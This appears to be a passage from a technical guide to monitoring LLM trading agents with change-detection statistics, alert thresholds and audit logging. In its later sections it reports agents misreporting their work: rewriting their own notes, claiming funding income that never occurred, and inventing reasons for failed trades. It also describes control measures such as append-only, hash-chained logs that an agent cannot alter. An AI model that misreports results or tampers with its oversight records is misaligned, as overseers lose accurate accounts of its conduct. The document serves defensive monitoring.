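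In 1971, Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, no method with the same average run length as CUSUM can have a meaningfully shorter worst-case detection delay. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any average run length. Both results assume independent observations, a sudden and lasting change, and known distributions before and after it.

The theory also shows how delay depends on the size of the shift and the rate of false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly:

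delay ≈ 2 × ln(average run length) ÷ δ²

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five trades to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. Halving the size of the shift makes the delay about four times as long.

Checks on return forecasts can be slow to detect drift. Suppose a strategy's average daily return falls by 0.15 standard deviations, the same shortfall as in the earlier backtest example. A one-sided CUSUM designed for exactly this shift, with one false alarm in 1,000 trading days, would take about 160 trading days to detect it. By Moustakides's result, no other test of the same daily returns could have a shorter worst-case delay without more frequent false alarms. To detect the problem sooner, the operator needs different data, such as the individual trades or partial outcomes.

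### When the published run lengths are wrong

The published figures are correct only if the operator knows the normal average and standard deviation of the gaps exactly, but the operator has to estimate them from past trades. With 50 independent trades, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, every later gap looks slightly too high, and Siegmund's formula gives an average run length of about 280 instead of 465. If it is too low by twice as much, the average run length is about 116. If instead the true standard deviation is 25% higher than the estimate, a false alarm occurs about every 90 trades.

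Extreme gaps also make false alarms more frequent. If the gaps had the same standard deviation but followed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for such data, a Shewhart chart would raise a false alarm about every 85 trades instead of every 370. CUSUM should suffer less because it combines many trades, but one gap above 5.5 is enough to push it over a threshold of 5. Capping each gap at 3 prevents this because one trade can then add at most 2.5 to the total. The cap also slows the response to a sudden, severe failure, so catching one quickly would need a separate limit.

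Dependence between trades can make the test even less reliable. In an extreme case, a second copy of the agent makes every trade at the same time and price as the original, so each gap enters the total twice. A false alarm then comes about every 70 trades instead of every 465. Hygentra's paired agents overlapped less. Combining simultaneous trades in the same asset into one observation removes much of this dependence, but not the part caused by market conditions that last for hours or days.

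Finally, an operator rarely knows the size of the shift in advance. A CUSUM with k at 0.5 and h at 5 takes about 140 trades to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 10 for the shift it was designed for. One solution is to estimate the shift from the data for every possible starting point and use the combination that fits best. Shin and colleagues note that this takes more memory and computing time with every observation. Limiting the calculation to a window of recent trades solves that problem, but the best window length depends on the unknown shift.

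### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors to guarantee a minimum average run length even when the full distribution of the data is unknown. The method is easiest to understand as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose an agent predicts a range for the cost of each trade, and the actual cost should exceed the top of that range on no more than 10% of trades. Before each trade, an imaginary gambler stakes all their money on the result. The bet multiplies the money by 3 if the cost is above the range and by 7/9 if it is not. At a rate of 10%, the average multiple is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. If the true rate has risen to 30%, the money tends to grow.

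Nobody knows when the change will happen, so the monitor adds a new gambler with $1 before every trade. If L_t is the multiple on trade t, the total held by all the gamblers is:

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. With α at 0.002, the threshold is 500:

| Trade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
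| Cost above range? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 | 19.8 | 62.4 | 190 | 573 |

The guarantee holds because after N trades the gamblers have put in N dollars, and if nothing has changed they can't expect to hold more than that, whatever rule decides when to stop. The expected total at the alarm is therefore no more than the expected number of trades, which is the average run length. The total at the alarm is at least 1 ÷ α, so the average run length is also at least 1 ÷ α.

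The test requires only that, given everything that happened before a trade, the chance of a cost above the range is at most 10%. The costs can follow any distribution, so heavy tails cause no extra false alarms, and the trades don't have to be independent. Two simultaneous trades in the same share would still break the guarantee if the monitor counted them separately, because the result of one makes the same result likelier for the other. Ranges that are too narrow in volatile weeks would also break it, even if they are right on average over a year.

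Counting only whether a cost was above the range ignores its size, which slows detection. Other bets use the size but need further assumptions, such as known upper and lower bounds. Shin and colleagues tested such a bet on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was −1 or worse. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the detector identified an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The example illustrates the method well, but the researchers already knew about the improvement when they chose it.

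E-detectors also help when the size of the change is unknown. An average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so a monitor can run some with bets suited to small changes and others to large ones, and compare the average of their totals with the same threshold.

Lorden's older method starts a new sequential test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of them rejects. If each test has at most probability α of ever rejecting wrongly, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1 ÷ α. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) replaces the tests with confidence sequences, which are ranges that contain the true average at all times with a stated probability. The monitor starts a new sequence at every trade and raises an alarm when no single value lies inside all of them. The operator doesn't need to know the normal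 average in advance.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also treats the conditions before and after the change as unknown. Its detector calculates the evidence for a change against every distribution that could have produced all the data, and uses the smallest result. It raises an alarm only if no single distribution explains the whole record. Either method could monitor an agent with no trading history, but neither can detect a cost model that was wrong from the first trade, because the results would be consistently bad and show no change.

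### Early false alarms

A long average run length doesn't rule out frequent early false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on the first trade with probability one half and otherwise waits until trade 999. Its average run length is 500, but half of all agents would stop after one trade for no reason. Ramdas (2026) uses a smaller example of this kind in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* to show that the average alone is too weak a requirement.

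E-detectors avoid the problem. If the threshold is b and nothing has changed, then for any number of trades t:

probability of an alarm within t trades ≤ t ÷ b

With a threshold of 500, the chance of a false alarm in the first t trades is at most t/500, which is 0.2% for the first trade and 10% for the first 50. The bound also holds if the operator decides how long to monitor based on the results so far, with t replaced by the average length of monitoring. Ramdas also proved the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this stronger bound is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. An operator who wants this protection can therefore consider only e-detectors without losing anything. Many rules that guarantee only the average number of trades before a false alarm do not satisfy the bound.

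The protection slows detection if a change is present from the start. Ramdas compares two charts for normally distributed data, both with an average run length of 100. One uses the same limit throughout. The other has a low limit for the first observation, with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a slightly higher limit afterwards. If the average has already risen by one standard deviation, the second chart detects it on the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the first chart. No e-detector with that threshold can do better than 9%. But in the worst case the second chart takes 11.5 observations to detect a change, compared with 10.8 for the first. An operator might accept a higher chance of early false alarms just after replacing a cost model, when someone is watching the agent anyway.

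No test can detect every kind of change. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) includes a bound on early false alarms in its definition of a detectable change. Under this definition, when observations are independent, the changes of interest are detectable only if each makes some pattern over a fixed number of observations more likely than it could be under any conditions that count as normal. An operator who defines "normal" broadly enough to include every past crisis may therefore be unable to detect a new one.

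A stricter option is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5% over the agent's lifetime. Saha and Ramdas show how to do this by giving later gamblers smaller stakes. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the monitor takes longer to detect drift the longer the agent has been running well.

### Conformal test martingales

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal test martingales, which need no baseline. These tests require only that the observations before the change be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same results is equally likely. Independent results from the same distribution are exchangeable.

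After each trade, the monitor ranks the new gap against all the gaps so far and converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the new gap is the third largest of 100, p is about 0.025. As long as the gaps are exchangeable, the values of p are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the gaps.

The monitor then bets that the values of p are not evenly spread. One such bet multiplies the money by 1 ÷ (2√p), which averages 1 if p is evenly spread. A p of 0.025 multiplies the money by about 3.2, while a p of 0.5 reduces it to 71%. If costs rise, high ranks become common and the money grows. Shin and colleagues show that the method fits into their framework, so a monitor can start a new bet at every trade and raise an alarm at 1 ÷ α with the same guaranteed average run length.

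Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption for trading because volatile days tend to cluster, and a cluster could cause an alarm even if the agent's cost model had not become less accurate. Dividing each gap by the volatility forecast for that trade should help, but only as far as the forecasts are accurate. The ranks also adapt to a change. After several hundred expensive trades, another one is no longer unusual, so a monitor that has not raised an alarm by then may never raise one.

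### ADWIN

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and, after each new one, checks possible ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a cut-off, it drops the oldest results and checks again. Each drop signals a change. For results between 0 and 1, the cut-off is:

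cut-off = √[ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ (2m)], where m = 1 ÷ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each step. The guarantee requires independent results within a known range, so an operator would have to cap and rescale the standardised gaps. The operator does not need to know the old average, the new one or the best window length to use ADWIN.

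In return, ADWIN is slow to detect changes. Suppose costs were above the predicted range on 10% of the last 500 trades, and the rate then rises to 30%. With δ at 0.002, the difference of 0.2 exceeds the cut-off only after about 280 more trades. The e-detector with a threshold of 500 would typically need no more than about 40, although its bets are set using the correct rates before and after the change. ADWIN's cut-off is cautious, so its real rate of false alarms on independent data is likely to be well below δ.

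ADWIN's main advantage over the other methods is that it also selects which results to keep for later use. After ADWIN detects a change and cuts the window, the remaining results come mostly from the new conditions, so their average is an up-to-date estimate of how often costs exceed the range. Slow drift is harder to handle because the old and new results differ only slightly at any split. The window can grow long and out of date before the difference is large enough to cut it.

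## Setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

Before choosing a threshold, an operator should work out how many trades it takes to detect the change that matters. Collecting enough trades may take a few weeks for a change in trading costs, but it often takes several years for a change in returns. No threshold can greatly shorten the wait for returns without causing constant false alarms.

### How much evidence a change needs

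Suppose a monitor averages n standardised gaps to test whether costs have risen. If nothing has changed and the gaps are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √n, so it exceeds 1.645 ÷ √n only 5% of the time. A test with that cut-off is a one-sided 5% test. Its power is the probability that it detects a real rise of δ standard deviations. For a power of 80%, δ has to be 0.84 ÷ √n above the cut-off, or about 2.49 ÷ √n in total, which gives:

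n ≈ 6.2 ÷ δ²

*Notes on the Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2021) also gives a constant of 2.7 for a shorter test with a power of 50%, which misses half of all real changes.

If an agent's slow orders become 8 basis points more expensive and the noise is 80 basis points, δ is 0.1 and the test needs about 620 orders. If the agent places 20 orders a day of $500,000 each, that takes about six weeks, and the rise costs an extra $248,000 in that time. A CUSUM designed to detect the same rise, with one false alarm in 25,000 orders, would need about 780 orders.

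These figures assume that the operator knows the normal average exactly. If the operator estimates it from past orders, the test needs about 1,240 orders before the change and another 1,240 after it. Correlation between successive gaps also weakens the evidence. Pav's correction amounts to multiplying n by (1 + ν) ÷ (1 − ν), where ν is the correlation between one gap and the next. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the requirement from 620 orders to 930.

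Detecting a decline in returns takes far longer. If the annual Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, the mean annual return falls by one standard deviation, which takes about six years to detect with 80% power. A fall from 1 to 0.5 takes about 25 years. Measuring the same returns daily doesn't help, because the fall from 1 to 0 is then only 0.063 daily standard deviations, and the formula gives about 1,560 trading days, or six years.

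Luck can easily mislead an operator. With normally distributed returns, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about one year in six. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) simulated 40 three-year histories of such a strategy and found a wide range of plausible account values throughout the three years.

### Minimum track record length

Fund investors have a similar question, which is how long a good record must be before they can rule out luck. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, showed how to calculate the answer for returns that are not normally distributed:

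minimum number of periods = 1 + [1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²] × [z ÷ (SR − SR*)]²

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, SR* is the ratio the investor wants to rule out, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) tabulates the results. Distinguishing a measured annual ratio of 1 from zero takes 2.71 years with normally distributed daily returns and 3.62 years with monthly returns that include occasional large losses.

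Occasional large losses can undermine a track record that looks excellent. López de Prado describes a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns were normally distributed, we could be 98.2% confident that its true ratio was above zero. Its actual returns had strong negative skewness and many extreme values, which reduced that confidence to 91.3%.

The minimum track record length does not account for power, so it is shorter than the six years from the sample-size formula. If a strategy's true ratio is 1, its measured ratio over 2.71 years will be below 1 about half the time and so fail the test. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list the neglect of power and sample length among five recurring errors in the use of Sharpe ratios. An operator who treats 2.71 years as the time needed to detect a failed strategy makes this error, because the chance of detecting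 it by then is only about one half.

Some forecasts provide evidence faster than a portfolio's total return does. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) tested language-model agents that propose investment factors, which are scores for ranking stocks by expected return. They compared each factor's daily ranking of stocks in the CSI 500, an index of 500 Chinese companies, with the next day's returns. Even with so many stocks, a genuine factor took about 500 trading days to pass their test.

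### Running many monitors at once

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one monitor can be unmanageable for a whole system. Suppose an operator has 20 agents and checks ten quantities for each, once a day. If each of the 200 monitors has an average run length of 465 days, the operator gets a false alarm about every 2.3 days. To get only one a quarter, or every 63 trading days, each monitor needs an average run length of about 12,600 days.

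For a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, the threshold has to rise from 5 to about 8.3. Large changes remain easy to detect at that threshold, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation increases from about 10 days to 17. The delay grows more for small changes, from about 38 days to 89 for a shift of half a standard deviation.

Correlation between the monitors makes false alarms arrive in clusters but does not change their average number. An operator may have several quiet weeks and then a morning with fifteen alarms, and one investigation may be enough for all of them.

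It makes sense to run both a pooled test and a separate test on each agent's gap, because pooling is better for detecting a change that affects every agent but nearly useless for a change that affects only one. Suppose a broker's service gets slightly worse and all 200 gaps rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. A test on any one gap would take about 620 days to detect the rise. If the gaps are independent, their daily average has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a test on the average takes about three days. Even an average correlation of 0.05 between the gaps raises this to about 34 days. If only one gap shifts, by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.005. The pooled test would then take more than 1,200 days to detect the shift, compared with about six for a test on that gap alone.

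A pooled alarm also doesn't identify what has changed. That takes a list of flagged items, and statisticians often limit the errors in such a list by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of entries that are wrong. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, found that this conflicts with change detection. Even if nothing ever changes, any monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. An operator who waits for that alarm gets a list in which every entry is wrong, so the worst-case false discovery rate is 100%, however long the average run length.

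Their solution is to limit the error relative to the expected length of monitoring. If an operator expects to monitor for 63 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1 ÷ 63 per day. Their procedure runs an e-detector for each data stream and ranks the totals. With 200 streams, a stream needs a total of 126,000 to be flagged on its own. If five streams reach 25,200 at the same time, all five are flagged. The guarantee holds even if the streams depend on each other, provided that each e-detector remains valid when the operator uses data from all the streams to decide when to stop.

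Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, controlled the false discovery rate at each point in time. Their charts keep running after an alarm instead of restarting from zero, so they can also show when the problem has ended. For this to work, the CUSUM needs an upper limit. Without one, a CUSUM that rose by 0.5 a trade for 200 trades would take another 200 normal trades to come back down.

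Strict control of false discoveries can reduce a portfolio's risk-adjusted returns. Qu and colleagues used ten years of Chinese share prices to compare their test with three looser ones that imitate common practice. Their test accepted an average of 11.7 factors per run that later performed too poorly to be worth trading. The looser tests accepted 86 to 196 such factors when a simple script proposed them, and 37 to 78 when a language model did. Yet the portfolio built from the strictly tested factors had a lower Sharpe ratio after costs than one built with no test at all. This was partly because the strict test took a long time to accept good factors, while the untested portfolio was already earning returns from them. The strict test also tended to select factors with strong short-term signals, which were expensive to trade.

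### Weighing false halts against slow detection

An operator can choose a threshold by estimating what each kind of error costs. Under the earlier approximation for CUSUM's detection delay, the combined cost of false halts and late detection is lowest at this value:

best average run length ≈ F × δ² ÷ (2 × r × L)

F is the cost of a false halt, r is the frequency of real changes per trade, and L is the extra loss on each trade until the alarm.

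The earlier agent makes 200 purchases a day and pays an extra $500 on each when costs rise by 10 basis points, or one standard deviation (δ = 1). If a false halt costs $10,000 in missed trades and staff time, and a real change happens once a quarter (every 12,600 trades), the best average run length is 10,000 × 12,600 ÷ (2 × 500) = 126,000 trades. This means about two and a half years between false halts, which a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 achieves with a threshold of about 9.9.

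| CUSUM threshold | Trading days between false halts | Trades to detect a change | Yearly cost of false halts | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | $537,000 | $21,000 | $558,000 |
| 8.5 | 158 | 17 | $16,000 | $35,000 | $51,000 |
| 9.9 | 639 | 20 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $44,000 |
| 12 | 5,223 | 24 | $500 | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| 15 | More than 100,000 | 30 | Almost nothing | $61,000 | $61,000 |

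Setting the threshold too low does much more harm here than setting it too high, because false halts increase quickly as the threshold falls, while the delay grows slowly as it rises.

Operators rarely know how often real changes happen, but in this example a wrong guess adds little cost. If changes came once every three years instead of once a quarter, the best threshold would be about 12.4. Using 9.9 instead would add about $3,000 a year, and using 12.4 when changes come every quarter would add about $6,000. The frequency has a larger effect on how much staff can trust an alarm. At a threshold of 9.9, about 9% of halts are false if changes come every quarter, compared with more than half if changes come every three years.

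Errors in the other assumptions matter more. If the true standard deviation of the gaps is 25% higher than the operator's estimate, the agent halts falsely about every 22 trading days instead of every 639, which costs about $113,000 a year. If a real change adds 5 basis points instead of 10, the CUSUM takes about 120 trades to detect it, and the loss per change is about $31,000, three times the loss from a 10-point change. An operator who expects changes of different sizes should therefore run more than one CUSUM and raise the thresholds to offset the extra false alarms.

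A Bayesian monitor accounts for how often changes occur. In Albert Shiryaev's method, described in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), the monitor updates the probability of a change after every trade and raises an alarm when that probability passes a limit. Suppose the next gap is 20 times as likely after a change as before one. That trade would raise a 2% probability of a change to 29%, but a 0.1% probability to only 2%.

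With a limit of 95%, the chance that the alarm comes before any change is at most 5%, but only if the assumed frequency of changes is right. An operator can avoid relying on that assumption by choosing the limit to give a fixed average run length. Halme and Koivunen did this in a simulation with a shift of half a standard deviation and an average run length of 1,000. They compared CUSUM with Bayesian monitors that assumed a change once in 50 or once in 1,000 observations. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the Bayesian monitors detected many later changes faster.

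The cost formula assumes that the loss per trade is constant and that an alarm ends the losses. An agent that doubles its position after every loss would break the first assumption. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for costs that grow exponentially with delay. It adds a constant to the total after every observation so that the total reaches the threshold sooner. A fixed limit on losses is simpler and doesn't require an estimate of how fast they grow.

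The operator must also decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. After a year of 200 trades a day, a test could detect a rise in cost of about a tenth of a basis point, or $5 a trade, which would be too small a rise to justify a halt. Qu and colleagues' monitor retires a factor only when its predictive power no longer covers its trading costs. The operator of an execution agent could similarly test whether costs have risen enough to make the agent's usual trades unprofitable.

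### Scaling by volatility

Operators often adjust the standard deviation for current market conditions because a small error in it causes so many false halts. If volatility doubles and the monitor keeps using the old standard deviation, a Shewhart chart with limits at ±3 standard deviations raises a false alarm on about 13% of trades instead of 0.27%. Dividing each gap by a volatility forecast for that trade keeps the false alarm rate roughly constant.

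Estimating the scale from the agent's own recent gaps can hide a lasting rise in costs. Suppose the gaps normally average zero with a standard deviation of 10 basis points, and the monitor divides each one by the square root of the average squared gap over the last month. If costs then rise by 20 basis points, the average standardised gap should be 2. But after a month the scale has grown from 10 to about 22, so the average is only 0.9, and even a much larger rise could not push it above 1. A CUSUM with k = 1, the usual choice for detecting a shift of two standard deviations, would then fall on average instead of rising.

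Subtracting a recent average is even worse, because a lasting rise in costs eventually becomes part of the average and no longer shows up in the gap. Short windows can also hide large gaps. If the monitor calculates the mean and standard deviation from the last ten gaps, including the newest, no gap can score above 2.85, so an alarm set at 3 would never go off.

It is safer to calculate the scale from market volatility and the order's planned duration, using only data from before the trade. The normal average should stay fixed until someone deliberately changes it. The monitor should also compare the actual scatter of the gaps with the forecast. With 100 independent, normally distributed gaps, the measured standard deviation has an error of about 7%, so an increase of 25% would stand out. In a thinly traded market, the agent's own orders can raise volatility, so even a market-based scale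 will hide some of the damage. A dollar limit avoids this problem and also keeps the acceptable loss from tripling when volatility triples.

High volatility is also an unreliable sign that a strategy has stopped working. In Sanderink's study of AI-related shares, the model's 90-day rankings lost their value in 2021 and again in 2024 without volatility rising noticeably. Sanderink tested a rule that stopped trading when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the American stock market, was unusually high. The rule raised false alarms in three profitable periods, and its AUC for identifying bad days was 0.449, slightly worse than chance. A monitor based on the model's recent results scored 0.721. These are simulated results for one group of shares, but they support using volatility to scale a test rather than to replace it.

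### Tiered thresholds

A single threshold treats a note in a log and a complete halt as equally serious. Under the cost formula, the best average run length is proportional to the cost of a false alarm, so cheap responses should have lower thresholds. Using the same agent and assuming that a false alarm costs $100 to review or $2,500 if it halves the agent's order size, the thresholds would be:

| Response | CUSUM threshold | Cost of a false alarm | Trading days between false alarms | Trades to detect a change |
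|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the gap and review it | 5.3 | $100 | 6 | 11 |
| Halve the order size | 8.5 | $2,500 | 158 | 17 |
| Halt | 9.9 | $10,000 | 639 | 20 |

These thresholds are starting points, because the formula assumes that each response stops the loss completely. Logging stops it only if someone acts on the log, and halving the orders prevents only about half of it.

If costs suddenly rise by one standard deviation, the halt comes only about three trades after the cut in size, so the middle level achieves little. It is more useful for slow drift. If costs rise by half a standard deviation, the halt comes about 30 trades after the cut, which gives staff at least a little time to find the cause. A very large single loss should halt the agent immediately, whatever the CUSUM total.

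Cutting the order size also changes the data. Under the square-root formula, orders half as large have about 29% less price impact, so an error in the impact model produces smaller gaps. The total may then fall even though the model is still wrong, so the operator should not restore the full size just because the total has dropped below 8.5. Setting a lower limit for restoring it, and requiring a minimum number of trades at the smaller size first, would stop the agent from switching back and forth between the two sizes.

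More levels do not necessarily work better. Sanderink tried adjusting the size of the portfolio continuously according to a score based partly on the model's recent results. In the final 14 months, this gave a Sharpe ratio of −0.34, compared with 0.93 for a version that either traded normally or stopped, and 1.65 for the strategy left alone. Over the whole study, the version that could stop did not trade 47.2% of the time, and the rankings were bad on 80% of the days it skipped. A monitor can therefore stop trading mostly on days with bad rankings and still reduce profits. Fourteen months is far too short to settle which design is best.

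Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls for actions that have high stakes or are hard to reverse, layered so that one can catch what another misses. It classes financial transactions as irreversible. It does not propose numerical thresholds, but an operator could apply the principle by setting a lower alert threshold for transfers out of an account than for trades in a liquid share, which the agent can usually resell at a small cost.

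### When staff ignore alerts

Tiered controls failed at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating a $444 billion basket. The order system had soft blocks, which traders could override, and hard blocks, which they could not.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's banking supervisor, the order triggered 711 alerts in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader was able to override without reading them all. The FCA (2024) found that two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. The rest continued, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the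 order about 15 minutes after entering it.

Two monitoring teams could have caught the problem sooner. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only eight. The other team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about orders above the $25 million limit. The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million and the FCA £27.8 million.

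The limits were also poor. The firm's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York did. The hard limit for a single share within a basket was $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million. A well-chosen hard limit on the total would have stopped the whole order without anyone having to read an alert.

In May 2018, an exchange rejected a firm's large buy and sell orders, which were meant to offset each other. Staff worked through the alerts in sequence because the system did not rank them by size or urgency. They resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert for the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

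This is good evidence that people can miss even very large numbers of warnings, but it doesn't measure how quickly staff lose interest when most alerts are false. That probably depends on the share of alerts worth reading. At a CUSUM threshold of 5 in the earlier example, the agent would have about 54 false halts and four real ones a year, so someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 93% of the time.

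Operators can reduce the burden of false alarms by combining alerts with the same cause, ranking them by the money at risk and recording which ones led to action. A language-model agent should not be able to dismiss alerts about its own trades, because the control would then depend on the judgment it is supposed to check.

### Testing thresholds before use

An operator can test for false alarms by replaying stored predictions and outcomes from periods when the agent was working normally. These periods should be separate from those used to estimate the normal average and standard deviation, or the test will understate the false alarm rate. They should include both volatile and calm weeks. The operator should not exclude periods because they triggered an alarm, since that would remove the false alarms the test is meant to count.

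A replay can quickly show that a threshold is far too low, but confirming a long average run length takes much more data. If a monitor raises no alarm in 250 days, the operator can be 95% confident only that its average run length is above about 83 days. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 630 days would take about seven and a half years without an alarm. Operators can create longer artificial histories by rearranging blocks of several days, which preserves some of the clustering but can't add market conditions missing from the original data.

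The operator tests detection by adding faults to the same records. For example, a program can pick a random trade, add 10 basis points to the cost of every later purchase, and count the trades until the alarm. Repeating this a thousand times gives the average delay, the slowest cases and the share of faults that the monitor misses. Other tests should include a gradual rise in cost, a wider scatter with no change in the average, missing fills and a price feed that has stopped updating. The last two matter because a monitor that silently skips incomplete records may show no problem.

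Inserting faults into stored records tests only the statistics used to detect them. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, when following orders through several systems could have exposed gaps between the controls. A fault test should therefore also run through a copy of the live system, from the incoming data to the person or program that has to respond.

That test also measures response time, which calculations of detection delay usually omit. If staff take 15 minutes to act on an alarm, an agent making 200 purchases in a six-and-a-half-hour day will make about eight more. At a loss of $500 each, these add roughly $4,000 to the $10,000 lost before the CUSUM raised the alarm.

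## Logging an anomaly and finding its cause

An alarm shows that an agent's results have moved away from its predictions, but not why. A wrong log entry, a disabled stop, a change in the market and an outdated cost model can all produce the same gap, and each needs a different response. For example, if a bad timestamp caused the gap, an operator who recalibrates the cost model will make a working model worse.

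### What to record

Suppose the agent that makes 200 purchases a day pays more than expected for one of them, and its CUSUM passes the threshold for a review. A useful record of the anomaly would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Slippage of 5 basis points, stored before the order |
| Versions | Cost model 7, prompt 12, the exact language model and its settings |
| Inputs | Price of $50.00, spread, volume and volatility forecasts, with the time each arrived |
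| Source of the decision | The language model's own reply, not a backup rule |
| Order | Buy 10,000 shares, with the broker's order number |
| Confirmed fills | 10,000 shares at an average of $50.12, from the broker |
| Gap | 19 basis points, or 1.8 when standardised |
| Test statistic | CUSUM rose from 4.7 to 6.0 |
| Threshold | 5.3 |
| Response | Sent for review at full order size, with the reviewer's name and later finding |

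The monitor has to log the same fields for ordinary trades, so the investigator can compare trades made since the CUSUM was last at zero with earlier ones.

The log should also include decisions not to trade. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design where a supervising program writes exactly one entry for each proposal it receives. If it refuses the proposal, it records which rule would have been broken. Without those entries, an agent whose orders keep failing a check looks the same in the log as one that isn't proposing any.

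The source of the decision matters because many systems have a backup for when the language model fails. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models assess company news and the economy, and fixed rules take over if a reply is unusable. Its paper account, which trades at live prices without real money, ran entirely on the backup rules between 11 March and 28 August 2026. The account gained 34.5% in that period, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%, but this return is no evidence about the language models. Jia and colleagues now log the source of every answer and the reason for any fallback.

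### Protecting the record

The log should be append-only, which means programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. If a broker corrects a fill the next day, the monitor adds a new entry that refers to the old one. The old value still matters because the agent may have acted on it.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stronger standard, tamper-evident records, which let an auditor detect later changes, deletions and gaps. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the match with the next one. An agent with full access to the log could still recalculate every code, so the monitor should regularly send the latest code to a system that the agent can't reach.

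The agent should not have permission to write to the log. Language-model agents routinely summarise and rewrite their notes, so they can corrupt their own records without intending to deceive. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied several hundred agents that users had set up on their company's platform to trade on Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money. About two-thirds of the agents' 77,269 memory operations condensed existing notes. Some agents also reported income from funding payments, although the simulation made none. Barton and colleagues therefore recalculate profits from the fills instead of accepting the agents' figures.

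An agent's explanation of a bad trade needs similar checks, since a language model can easily invent a strategic reason for a random failure. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, recommends that each explanation cite the order number and a code identifying the stored market data. If the agent blames a wide spread, an auditor can then check whether the spread was wide, but not whether it influenced the decision.

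An append-only log can still be missing entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that two programs writing to one log at the same time silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight lost 31.32%. Having a single program write all the entries avoids these collisions. Numbering the entries and comparing the total with the broker's list of orders would expose most other losses.

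### The order of diagnosis

Once the record is complete, the operator can work through the possible causes in this order:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| False or missing record | The gap disappears when the operator recalculates it from the broker's records | Add a correction, recalculate the test statistic and leave the model alone |
| Execution fault | The records are right, but the orders sent or filled differ from what the agent decided | Stop the affected kind of order and repair the system |
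| Market change | Execution was sound, and the model explains the gap when given actual market conditions | Trade smaller while the conditions last and update the forecasts |
| World-model error | The gap remains when the model has the actual conditions | Recalibrate the model |
| Changed agent behaviour | The agent decides differently on the same stored inputs | Restore the last version that worked, or clear the faulty notes |

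Each check depends on the ones before it. For example, rerunning a cost model is pointless if the fills are wrong. The early checks are also much faster. Comparing a log with a broker's statement takes minutes, while distinguishing a market change from a model error can take hundreds of trades.

The order is a default, and an operator who has an obvious lead, such as an edit to the agent's prompt an hour before the alarm, should start there instead. When losses are large, the operator should not wait for a diagnosis before halting the agent.

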